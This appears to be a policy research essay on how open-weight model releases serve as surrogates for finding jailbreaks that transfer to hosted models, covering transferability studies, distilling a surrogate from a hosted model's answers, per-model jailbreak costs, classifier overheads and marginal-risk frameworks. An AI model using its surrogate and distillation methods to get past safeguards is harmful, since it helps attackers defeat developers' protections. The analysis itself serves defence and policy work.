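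Suppose a developer closes an account after ten harmful attempts, and a direct search for a jailbreak takes 100 attempts. The direct attacker would use up ten accounts for one success, while an attacker with a surrogate would usually need only one account, even against Claude. If the developer never closes accounts, both attackers can continue indefinitely, and the surrogate saves only the price of the extra queries. An equal-budget experiment would therefore be most informative on hosted models whose developers monitor users most closely.

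## What one more release adds to the models already public

In late 2026, attackers already have dozens of open-weight models to use as surrogates. How much easier one more makes it to attack hosted models depends on whether it produces working jailbreaks that the older ones don't, and transfer rates from a single surrogate can't show whether it does.

### Similar models share weaknesses

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested whether jailbreaks transfer better between models that process ordinary text in similar ways. A revised version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026.

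The researchers tested 20 open-weight models from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. Each model answered every prompt ten times, for about two million answers in total, and an AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it helped with the harmful request. The researchers defined a jailbreak's strength on a model as the average of its ten scores and its success as the highest.

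To measure similarity, the researchers gave the models 10,000 harmless prompts. Inside a model each prompt becomes a long list of numbers, called a representation, and prompts that the model treats as alike get similar lists. For each prompt, the researchers found the 100 other prompts with the closest representations. Each prompt and one of its neighbours form a link, and

similarity = links found in both models ÷ links found in either model

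Two models with a similarity of 0.5 agree on about 67 of a prompt's 100 neighbours on average. Few pairs scored higher than that.

For each pair, the researchers checked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. They used AUROC, which is the chance that a jailbreak that works on the second model was stronger on the first than one that fails on the second. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect prediction.

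Highly similar pairs never showed weak transfer by this measure. Less similar pairs varied, and some also showed strong transfer. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, transfer rose fairly steadily with similarity.

The paper's 380 pairs give only 190 separate results, because it counts each pair once in each direction and the researchers averaged the two. Only six of the models have at least 14 billion parameters, which makes 15 pairs, and three of those six are Llama models of the same size.

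AUROC also doesn't measure how often jailbreaks transfer. If B's model resists 99% of jailbreaks, a similar surrogate may still help an attacker identify the 1% that work, which is valuable when B closes accounts after a few failed attempts.

Transfer also depends on the kind of jailbreak. According to the revised version, jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character transfer far more often than ones that hide the request in a cipher. The researchers attribute this to models representing ordinary language in similar ways but each handling ciphers differently. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes an extreme case in which attacks on a language model's internal representations jailbroke that model but did not transfer to others.

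### Making a surrogate more similar

Similar models might share jailbreaks for some other reason, such as similar safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore increased similarity deliberately through distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). They did this with three pairs from different families:

| Teacher | Student |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
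| Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 14B |

Each student trained on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and the researchers never sent the teacher a harmful request. To keep the student refusing harmful requests, they added 5,120 examples of its own refusals.

Similarity rose quickly and then levelled off. The largest rise was from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59. After the training, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher than they had before. New GCG attacks that the researchers built from the student's weights also transferred better.

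This is good evidence that similarity helps cause transfer, although Angell and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only three pairs of models, one training set-up and one kind of new attack. Distilling one Llama model into another barely changed their similarity, perhaps because they were already about as similar as this method could make them.

The experiment also suggests that an attacker who wants a surrogate for B's model needn't wait for a developer to publish a similar one. They could buy 52,000 ordinary answers from B and train a downloaded model on them. The paper's experiments took less than two weeks in total on one server with eight Nvidia H200 processors. B might notice someone collecting so many answers, but none of the requests would look like an attempt at misuse. If attackers can do this routinely, how closely A's model resembles B's at release matters less. A's model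 is then mainly useful as a starting point for distillation, and attackers already have many other models they can use for that.

### From open models to hosted ones

All 20 models in the study are open-weight, and none had the separate filters of a hosted service. Angell and colleagues also did not test mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Several important open-weight models, including Ergo and gpt-oss, have this design.

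B can measure how similar its hosted model is to an open one, but outsiders can't, because they can't see the hosted model's representations. On the day A publishes its weights, B could run the same 10,000 prompts through both models and check whether A's model is closer to B's than any earlier release was. A could do this before publication only with B's help.

A surrogate's resistance to jailbreaks matters as well as its similarity to the target. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) describes tests in which researchers sent jailbreaks that had worked on open models to five hosted ones, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B were harder to jailbreak than the other surrogates, and the jailbreaks developed on them transferred much more often. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues found the same pattern with gpt-oss-120B. If almost any attack works on a surrogate,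 success there shows little about whether an attack will work elsewhere.

A release therefore matters most when it resembles a hosted model more closely than earlier releases do, especially if it is also hard to jailbreak. A similarity test could identify a risky release but couldn't establish that a release is safe, because jailbreaks transferred strongly between some dissimilar models in Angell and colleagues' study. The test would also have to be repeated whenever B replaces its model.

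Comparing models' capabilities doesn't show what one more release adds. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI examined whether the model would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. OpenAI concluded in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it would not, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to a version of gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI had retrained to be harmful. Yet gpt-oss-120b was the best of the four surrogates that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues later compared.

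### Where the resemblance comes from

A developer's open and hosted models may resemble each other because the same people trained them in similar ways. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, says that OpenAI trained gpt-oss with methods informed by o3 and its other advanced internal models. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (Xiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) notes that models from the same family often have similar architectures or training data, and may therefore have fewer unique weaknesses. But attacks don't always work better on models from the same developer. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' attacks from gpt-oss-120B worked as often on Google's Gemini 3 Flash as on OpenAI's GPT-5.

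When an open-weight model is a better surrogate for attacking a hosted model because the same developer made both, the extra attacks fall mainly on that developer's hosted model, so they don't count toward the harm to other developers.

Distillation is different because it can make A's open model resemble B's hosted one. It became the subject of a trade dispute in 2026. MacCarthy writes that some American officials suggested they would soon impose export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation from American hosted models. Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association, led a campaign to defend open models.

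If the allegations are true, Angell and colleagues' results suggest a harm beyond the copying itself. A model trained on Claude's answers might be a better surrogate for Claude, even if all the answers were harmless. The improvement would depend on how much those answers contributed to its training. The student models in the experiment learned from one teacher and their own refusals, whereas a large developer would probably mix the answers with a lot of other data. If several developers distilled the same hosted model, their models would also tend to resemble each other, so the fourth or fifth might add little.

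A hosted model can also resemble an open one because its developer built it from the open one. *One Leak Away* (2025) studies models fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B Chat. It uses the original model's representations to predict whether a jailbreak will transfer to a fine-tuned version, with about 75% accuracy on versions not used to build the predictor. B has little reason to complain that A's release weakened its safeguards in this case, since it chose to build on A's model and could have used another.

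### Adding a fourth surrogate

Suppose attackers have three surrogates for B's model, with transfer rates of 5%, 8% and 12%, and A then publishes a fourth with a transfer rate of 10%. These figures are invented.

If only the best surrogate counts, the release adds nothing:

gain = max(0, 10% − 12%) = 0

But an attacker could also try a jailbreak from each surrogate on every request. If the successes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

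with three surrogates: 1 − (0.95 × 0.92 × 0.88) = 23.1%

with four surrogates: 1 − (0.95 × 0.92 × 0.88 × 0.90) = 30.8%

The release now adds 7.7 percentage points, although its transfer rate is lower than that of a surrogate attackers already had.

Which calculation is more accurate depends partly on B's monitoring. An attacker who can risk only one attempt per request will use the surrogate with the 12% rate, so the new surrogate doesn't help, even if its jailbreaks are very different. Independence matters only if the attacker can make several attempts before B closes the account.

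For such an attacker, the gain depends on how far the successes overlap. Xiang and colleagues provide some evidence, although they studied several targets, not several surrogates for one target. They attacked each open model in a group separately and counted a request as successful if any of the models gave a harmful answer. The last column below is calculated from the models' separate rates:

| Models and attack | Best single model | Whole group, measured | Whole group, if independent |
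|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, Vicuna 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with GCG | 46.2% | 75.0% | 81.5% |
| The same four, with a newer attack called ReMiss | 86.5% | 92.3% | 97.7% |
| Four models from the LLaVA family, which also accept images | 75.2% | 87.6% | 95.1% |
| Two LLaVA models of the same version | 34.3% | 38.9% | 45.3% |

Neither assumption is right for these groups. With GCG, the four models from different families were fairly close to independent. The two LLaVA models of the same version overlapped much more, and adding the weaker one raised the success rate by less than 5 points.

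Several surrogates for one hosted model would probably overlap more than several separate targets do. Their jailbreaks all have to get past the refusals of B's model, which presumably guards some requests more firmly than others, whichever surrogate the attacker used. Surrogates that closely resemble B's model will also tend to resemble each other. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery give another reason to expect overlap in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They extracted a pattern of internal activity from one type of jailbreak and used it to make quite different types less effective, which suggests that many jailbreaks exploit the same mechanism.

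For a typical new release, the best-only assumption is therefore probably closer to the truth, and the gain in this example is probably above zero but well below 7.7 points. A model trained very differently from earlier ones could add more if its jailbreaks succeed on requests where theirs fail.

Both calculations leave out an attacker who searches for a single jailbreak that works on all four surrogates. Such a jailbreak is less likely to depend on the quirks of one model, so the fourth surrogate might help the attacker more than its own transfer rate suggests.

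### Small additions and a large total

Releases that each add very little can still do a lot of harm together. Suppose each new release resembles B's model slightly more than the last and raises the best transfer rate by one percentage point. If evaluators ignore any increase of less than two points, they will approve every release. After twenty releases, the best rate will have risen from 12% to 32%, even if only the best surrogate counts.

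An evaluator could catch this by keeping a running total of what each release adds to the models already public at the time, because those additions always sum to the whole increase. But if evaluators compare each release with a world that contains all the others, including ones that came later or are only expected, the additions can sum to much less than the whole increase.

Xiang and colleagues' results show how large the difference can be. They measured the success rate for every combination of four models that accept images. At least one of the four gave a harmful answer to 93.3% of requests. Removing one model from the group lowered this figure as follows:

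| Model removed | Fall in the group's success rate |
|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 6.6 points |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 6.3 points |
| InstructBLIP | 5.8 points |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 3.1 points |

These drops sum to 21.8 points, so judging each model by what removing it would change leaves more than three quarters of the total unexplained. The same could happen with surrogates, and the more their successes overlap, the more of the total this method misses.

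### Dividing the total

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a result that several parties produce together. For surrogates, a model's Shapley value is the average amount it would add to the combined success rate if developers published the models one at a time, taken over all possible orders. Four models have 24 possible orders. The values always sum to the total combined success rate.

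In the earlier example, if only the best surrogate counts, the new model adds 10 points when it comes first and nothing when it comes after the model with the 12% rate. Its average over all the orders is 3.25 points. The table gives the results for all four models, in percentage points and partly rounded:

| Transfer rate | Added if last, best only | Shapley value, best only | Added if last, independent | Shapley value, independent |
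|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 1.25 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| 8% | 0 | 2.25 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 10% (new) | 0 | 3.25 | 7.7 | 8.8 |
| 12% | 2 | 5.25 | 9.4 | 10.7 |
| Total | 2 | 12 | 26.8 | 30.8 |

If only the best surrogate counts, and each model's contribution is measured as if it were released last, the contributions add up to only 2 of the 12 points. The Shapley value divides all 12 points among the models, so no developer can avoid its share by citing the other models.

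However, the Shapley value is a poor guide to whether A should publish, because that decision should depend on what the release would change. If attackers always use the model with the 12% rate, withholding the new one protects nobody. Attributing 3.25 points to A might then stop a release that would have helped users and done no additional harm. The Shapley value is better suited to purposes such as dividing the bill for a shared defence fund among developers that have already published. If developers were negotiating an agreement that would bind all of them, the relevant figure would be the total, because together they could prevent all of it.

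The division also changes with every release. A's release lowered the Shapley value of the model with the 12% rate from 7.17 points to 5.25, so that model's developer would owe less because another company had published a surrogate too. The method ignores the actual order of releases, so it treats a company that gave attackers their first good surrogate like one that gave them their twentieth.

The calculation requires a success rate for every combination of surrogates, measured separately for each hosted model. Four surrogates have 15 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. A regulator could estimate the values from a few hundred random orderings of the surrogates, but it would still have to run the attacks on B's model, with B's permission, and repeat them when B replaced the model.

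## Estimating the cost in money and in harm

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the cross-firm cost. The closest work is Commey (2026), *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, which uses an economic model to compare four release policies, from hosted access to open weights with minimal restrictions. Commey weighs the benefits of each policy against misuse harm and irreversible losses, but includes no separate term for damage to other developers' safeguards. Commey notes that a release can benefit a laboratory while third parties bear misuse costs that the laboratory doesn't insure. The inputs are illustrative, and each of the four policies comes out best under some set of inputs.

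*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) treats one company's openness as a benefit to a rival's product. When the first company publishes code and details of its architecture, customers can adapt the rival's model more cheaply.

An estimate of the cost therefore has to be built from its parts, and published figures cover only some of them:

| Part of the cost | What a release could add | What the published figures cover |
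|---|---|---|
| Successful misuse | More working jailbreaks, each doing harm until the developer closes it | The effort of finding a jailbreak, but not how many attackers find one or what harm they do |
| Staff time | Work to find and close those jailbreaks | Hours of testing, but not hours of repair |
| Classifier computing | Heavier screening of requests and answers | The extra computing that classifiers need |
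| Wrongly refused requests | Lost business when the screening becomes stricter | The share of harmless requests refused, but not what each refusal costs |
| Bounties | More payments to researchers who report jailbreaks | The maximum payments and one total |

### What it costs to break a hosted model

AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. An expert needed 10 minutes to find one in the earlier system and over 7 hours in the later system. At an assumed $200 an hour, that time would cost about $33 for the earlier system and over $1,400 for the later one.

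Both tests concerned biological misuse, which developers guard against unusually well. In *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies (2025) puts the time needed for a jailbreak at 5 hours for biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

An outsider would probably need longer than AISI's testers. OpenAI has given them unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and has switched off some of its enforcement while they worked. AISI also expects a novice to take far longer than its experts.

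FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, has estimated the cost in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four hosted models in July 2026 with 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 that an experienced tester built by hand. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. The random set yielded 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The hand-built set yielded 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither set yielded any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

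Dividing the money spent on the random search by the number of jailbreaks found gives $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of those found were close variants of each other. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of finding a single one, which is roughly

cost = price per attempt × jailbreaks tried × attempts per jailbreak

A thrifty attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests and runs the full 103-request test only on those that do well, while a wasteful one runs the full test on every candidate.

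| Model | Spending per jailbreak found | One jailbreak, thrifty attacker | One jailbreak, wasteful attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | $102 to $206 | $719 to $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | $307 to $581 | $1,900 to $6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The ranges for Grok and Gemini leave out biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that an attacker using their method would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

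These figures cover only what the developer charges for queries, not wages or lost accounts, and they assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) cautions that they are not market prices. The tests also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses and attacks that use a model's gradients. The figures are therefore a rough estimate of the cost of one kind of direct attack, and they don't cover attacks that use a surrogate.

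An attacker can't save more by using a surrogate than a direct attack costs, so these figures still cap the uplift outside biology at about $200 in queries for Grok 4.5 and $600 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. There is no such limit for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If another company's release makes any hosted models much cheaper to attack, those models are probably Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

### What defence costs the developer

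Anthropic has published the most about the cost of classifiers. Its first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, blocked 95% of the attacks that would have got past Claude's training alone. They raised computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a successor that raises computing costs by about 1% and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests.

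The savings came from better design. Anthropic first tried a classifier that evaluates each question together with its answer. It cut successful jailbreak attempts by more than half but increased compute use by 50%. Engineers then added an initial check that uses very little compute, so that the classifier evaluates only the exchanges that look suspicious.

For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on running its models (an assumed figure), the older system would cost $237 million a year and the newer one about $10 million. An estimate based on the 2025 figures would be more than twenty times too high a year later. Even with the newer system, an open release that led the developer to raise its classifier overhead from 1% to 1.1% would cost it $1 million a year.

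If we also assume that the same developer receives 10 billion harmless requests a year, the older classifiers would wrongly refuse 38 million of them and the newer ones 5 million. Most of those users probably lose a minute rewording the request, but a company investigating a break-in could lose much more. Anthropic's rates of wrongful refusal may also be too low for other kinds of misuse. The classifiers mainly guard against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and AISI suggests that areas with few innocent uses may be easier to defend without blocking harmless requests. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions.

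The figures for staff time cover testing safeguards but not repairing them. Anthropic's testers spent more than 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts to break the new classifiers. They found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. At an assumed $150 an hour, that work would have cost about $255,000. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 processor to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that comes to about $1 million.

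Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. A developer spends no staff time on a jailbreak it never hears about, so the estimate for that jailbreak consists entirely of the harm attackers do with it.

Bounties for universal jailbreaks have risen. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000, compared with up to $15,000 in an earlier programme. OpenAI paid up to $25,000 under its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and raised the reward to $50,000 in July 2026, according to its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026). The increases suggest that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find or that developers are keener to hear about them, but they don't show that open-weight models contributed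 to the increases.

These payments are small relative to the work involved. Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 drew 339 participants and over 300,000 chats, and four teams shared $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. An open-weight model might also help honest researchers find jailbreaks for hosted models. The developers of those models would then pay more bounties, but they could fix some of the vulnerabilities before criminals used them.

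Other developers' open-weight releases may account for little of this spending. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, after further investment in training. Astra is also much better at hacking than Sol, so OpenAI would presumably have needed most of that investment even without open-weight releases.

### A worked example

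All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a working jailbreak for a hosted model costs an attacker $6,000 without a surrogate and $3,950 with one, so the surrogate uplift is $2,050. Because jailbreaks are now cheaper, attackers produce 130 a year against each hosted developer instead of 100. Each one costs the developer $50,000 to handle, including staff time and any bounty. The added cost of defence is then

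30 × $50,000 = $1.5 million a year for each developer

and $6 million a year for four developers.

The example assumes a particular response by attackers, who produce 30% more jailbreaks when the cost falls by about a third. To vary the inputs separately, the calculation can be written as

added defence cost = m × J × [(c_d ÷ c_s)^e − 1] × w

Here m is the number of hosted developers, J is the number of working jailbreaks a year against each of them before the release, and w is the cost of handling one. As before, c_d and c_s are the attacker's costs without and with a surrogate. The exponent e measures how strongly attackers respond to a lower cost. The example implies that e is about 0.63, so halving the cost of a jailbreak would raise the number of working jailbreaks by about 55%.

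The formula leaves out harm. If attackers did $100,000 of damage with each extra jailbreak before the developer closed it, the 120 extra jailbreaks across four developers would add $12 million, twice the cost of defence. The $100,000 is only an illustration, because there is no published estimate of the damage per jailbreak. A jailbreak might produce a few insulting messages or help someone steal a hospital's records.

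### Putting in published figures

The published figures can replace or at least challenge some of these inputs:

| Input | Invented figure | Nearest published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's cost without a surrogate | $6,000 | $102 to $581 in queries for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro outside biology, over $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Attacker's cost with a surrogate | $3,950 | None |
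| Working jailbreaks a year | 100, rising to 130 | None |
| Cost of handling one | $50,000 | Bounties of up to $35,000 at Anthropic and $50,000 at OpenAI, but no figure for repairs |
| Number of hosted developers | 4 | FAR.AI tested models from 4 |

Since a surrogate can save little on attacks against Grok or Gemini, we can suppose the release affects only Anthropic and OpenAI. If the direct cost is $14,200 and the proportional saving is the same as before, an attack with a surrogate costs about $9,350. The number of jailbreaks would still rise by 30%.

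A hundred working jailbreaks a year seems high for these two companies, given how few their own testers and FAR.AI found, so suppose there are 10 and the number rises to 13. Suppose also that closing one takes 240 hours of staff time at $150 an hour, or $36,000, and that the developer pays its maximum bounty each time. The cost of handling one is then $71,000 at Anthropic and $86,000 at OpenAI, and the total is

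3 × $71,000 + 3 × $86,000 = $471,000 a year

This estimate is less than a tenth of the original $6 million, mostly because the guessed number of jailbreaks a year fell from 100 to 10. The published figures explain less of the drop. The estimate may also count the bounties in the wrong place, because a criminal who finds a jailbreak doesn't claim a bounty.

Small changes to the classifiers could easily cost more than this. If each company spent $1 billion a year on computing and raised its classifiers' overhead by a tenth of a percentage point in response to the release, together they would pay an extra $2 million a year. But one round of retraining may make a classifier block many related jailbreaks. If a developer would have retrained it anyway, handling three more jailbreaks might cost almost nothing.

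### Changing one input at a time

Going back to the original example, this is what happens to its $6 million when one input changes and the others stay the same:

| Input | Value in the example | Lower value and result | Higher value and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the attacker's cost that the surrogate saves | 34% | 10%: $1.4 million | 75%: $28 million |
| Attackers' response (e) | 0.63 | 0.2: $1.7 million | 1.5: $17 million |
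| Jailbreaks a year per developer before the release (J) | 100 | 10: $0.6 million | 1,000: $60 million |
| Cost of handling one (w) | $50,000 | $10,000: $1.2 million | $200,000: $24 million |
| Hosted developers (m) | 4 | 2: $3 million | 10: $15 million |

The cost is about $4,000 a year with every input at its lower value and $14 billion with every input at its higher value. The higher figure isn't realistic, because a developer facing 8,000 jailbreaks a year would redesign its safeguards or withdraw the model before paying $200,000 to handle each one. Still, the invented $6 million could be a hundred times too high or too low without contradicting any published measurement.

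The $6 million estimate also assumes that attackers had no surrogate before the release, but they already have dozens. If the best of these lowers the cost to $3,950 and the new model lowers it no further, then c_d ÷ c_s is $3,950 ÷ $3,950, or 1, and the added cost is zero. This holds however many jailbreaks there are and however much each one costs to handle.

If the new model is slightly better and lowers the cost to $3,800, attackers produce about 3 more jailbreaks a year against each developer, on top of the existing 130. Four developers then pay about $640,000 a year between them.

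### A small chance of a catastrophe

So far the example has left out the worst case, in which someone uses a jailbroken hosted model to help cause a catastrophe such as a deliberate epidemic. The expected cost of this is the increase in its probability due to the release, multiplied by the loss. The loss doesn't have to be very likely to exceed the $6 million that the four developers spend on defence:

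| Assumed loss | Yearly increase in probability that would cost $6 million |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | About 1 in 1,700 |
| $100 billion | About 1 in 17,000 |
| $1 trillion | About 1 in 170,000 |

If the catastrophe caused a loss of $100 billion and each of the 120 extra jailbreaks a year had a one in two million chance of leading to it, the expected loss would be $6 million a year, equal to the cost of defence. If the chance were one in 200,000, the expected loss would be $60 million a year, ten times that cost.

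Nobody can measure probabilities this small, and anyone can use them to justify keeping any model closed by picking a large enough loss. The same method can also support publication. If the new open-weight model helped defenders reduce the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by 1 in 17,000, that benefit alone would roughly offset the $6 million.

For a jailbreak to lead to a catastrophe, the attacker must also want to cause one, get something from the hosted model that they could not get otherwise, and carry out the plan in the real world. Biological misuse is the most likely route to losses on this scale, and FAR.AI's random search failed against all four models in this area. That failure makes a successful attack less likely, but it also means that a good surrogate could save an attacker the most in biology.

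Still, leaving the catastrophe out amounts to giving it a probability of zero, which is also a guess. It makes more sense to report it separately from the routine costs, because it would hide them in a single total. Including the probability at which it would outweigh those costs lets readers judge whether that probability is believable.

### The figures that are missing

Hosted developers could fill some of the gaps from their own records. They know how many jailbreaks they have detected and how long their staff took to close each one, though not how many they missed. They could publish these totals without describing the jailbreaks. Even a rough count would help, because the estimate is proportional to J, and the values tried here range from 10 to 1,000.

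An experiment with equal budgets could measure the saving from a surrogate. But to estimate the effect of a particular release, it would have to give both groups of testers all the older open-weight models and only one group the new one. The most common kind of release would make a difference of only a few per cent, which would be hard to detect without many testers.

The attackers' response is even harder to measure. A developer could compare the number of attempted jailbreaks before and after an important open-weight release. But developers of hosted models release new models and change their safeguards every few months, and either could change the number of attempts. Attackers who practise on their own computers might even make fewer visible attempts while succeeding more often. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, and one of them is closely related to this response. It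 is the number of attackers who could act only with an easily available public release, and the harm they would do.

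## Whether marginal-risk frameworks count the cost

Nobody is likely to collect these missing figures unless the people who judge open releases ask for them. Those people mostly ask about marginal risk, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) provides a widely cited method for assessing it.

### Six steps and seven kinds of misuse

Kapoor and colleagues apply the idea to deliberate misuse, and their baseline can be closed models, older technologies such as web search, or another relevant reference point. They adapted their method from threat modelling, in which computer-security specialists work out who might attack a system and how. For each kind of misuse, an analyst should:

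1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much of this misuse would happen without open models.
3. Describe the defences that would exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given the existing misuse and defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk, including with new defences.
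6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied their marginal-risk framework to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk to be low for using AI to find flaws in software. Hackers had long had programs for this, defenders could use the same programs, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that anyone had used an open model this way maliciously. They made that judgment in February 2024, long before GLM-5.3. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for altered sexual images of real people. Users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, the images had already harmed people, and many of the models ran on a phone or laptop, so nobody could stop them from spreading.

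Kapoor and colleagues also searched the literature and found seven kinds of misuse that people had linked to open models: biological weapons, cyberattacks, voice-cloning scams, spear phishing (fraudulent emails tailored to the victim), disinformation, non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material. They chose one study of each and checked how fully it covered the six steps. Only the study of child sexual abuse material, by Thiel and colleagues in 2023, covered them all. Of the other six, four had no evidence for step 4 and two had some. Kapoor and colleagues add that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, but it can't show by itself that open models increase the risk.

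The 2026 studies of transfer would be incomplete by this standard too, because they contain part of step 4 but little of step 2.

### Transfer attacks as a benefit of open models

None of the seven kinds of misuse is an attack on another developer's model, partly because Kapoor and colleagues sorted misuse by the harm it does to the public. Breaking B's safeguards is a way of causing several of these harms, so an analyst could discuss attacks on B's model under biological weapons or cyberattacks. Kapoor and colleagues don't do so in their own assessments.

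Kapoor and colleagues do mention transfer in an appendix listing research that relied on open models. They say the 2023 experiment by Zou and colleagues produced attacks that transfer from open models to closed ones, and they cite it as an example of how open models speed up science. They therefore count the experiment as a benefit, which is reasonable because developers of hosted models learned about a weakness from it. But attackers could use the same method, and Kapoor and colleagues don't count that as a risk.

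They came close to the subject again when they assessed the work of Seger and colleagues, which contains the early warning about transferred jailbreaks, but they looked only at its discussion of cyberattacks, which is mainly about malware. They criticized Seger and colleagues for, among other things, not comparing open models with attackers' other options, such as jailbreaking a closed model. They made a similar criticism of a study of pandemic risk by Gopal and colleagues. In both cases, they treated a jailbroken closed model as an alternative to an open one and did not consider that an attacker might have used the open model to find the jailbreak.

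### How a release can change the baseline

Kapoor and colleagues tell analysts to examine the safeguards on closed models instead of assuming that they work. This is good advice, but an analyst who follows it may still treat the strength of those safeguards as fixed, even though the release under assessment could weaken them.

Suppose, using invented figures, that misuse of developer B's hosted model causes $10 million of harm a year. Developer A then publishes its model's weights. Misuse of A's model causes $2 million of harm a year, and harm through B's model rises to $11 million because A's weights make jailbreaks easier to find. An analyst who assumes that harm through B's model stays at $10 million will report a marginal risk of $2 million, although the release added $3 million.

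The changed baseline also affects assessments of later releases. Suppose it costs an attacker $14,000 to get a dangerous answer from B's model, and A's release cuts this to $9,000. Another developer, C, then plans to publish a model from which an attacker could get the same answer for $8,000. C's release would save the attacker $1,000 compared with the current cost of attacking B, or $6,000 compared with the original cost. The $1,000 is the right figure for deciding whether C should publish, because nobody can undo A's release. But if the analyst who assessed A's release assumed that B's safeguards would stay the same, the other $5,000 never appears in any assessment.

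An analyst could count this effect without adding a step to the method:

- **Step 3** asks about defences in a world without open models. Tests of B's safeguards today take place in a world with dozens of surrogates. The analyst could report how well the safeguards hold against attackers with and without open weights, and the difference would show how much the surrogates matter.
- **Step 4** already covers cases where open models make an existing defence inadequate. Kapoor and colleagues' example is that AI-generated child sexual abuse material may overwhelm the police. A surrogate that helps attackers get past B's classifiers would be another example.
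- **Step 5** asks how easily people can defend against the new risk. If B can block most transferred jailbreaks, the analyst will probably report that the marginal risk is low. But B may have to pay for heavier screening to achieve this, and the method has no place to record that bill.

Step 5 is therefore the most likely to hide the cross-firm cost. The reported risk shrinks as B's defenses improve, even if B has spent millions of dollars on them because of A's release.

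Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, can't cover risks that nobody has thought of, and doesn't make companies coordinate. Attacks on hosted models fit better under coordination than under unforeseen risks, since the transfer experiment is in the paper's own appendix. On coordination, they note that open developers would have to work with social media platforms and model-sharing sites to reduce non-consensual sexual images. Open developers would have to work with hosted-model developers in much the same way to limit transferred jailbreaks.

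### The American government's version

NTIA also used marginal risk in its 2024 report, and most people who sent it comments agreed with the approach. Meta, for example, asked it to compare open models with closed ones and with older technologies. In NTIA's *Background* chapter, a risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions. It is not obvious that the use of an open model as a surrogate would meet them all:

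| Condition | Does use as a surrogate meet it? |
|---|---|
| The risk is greater when a model's weights are widely available than when they are not | Yes. Attackers can practise unobserved only on a model they run themselves |
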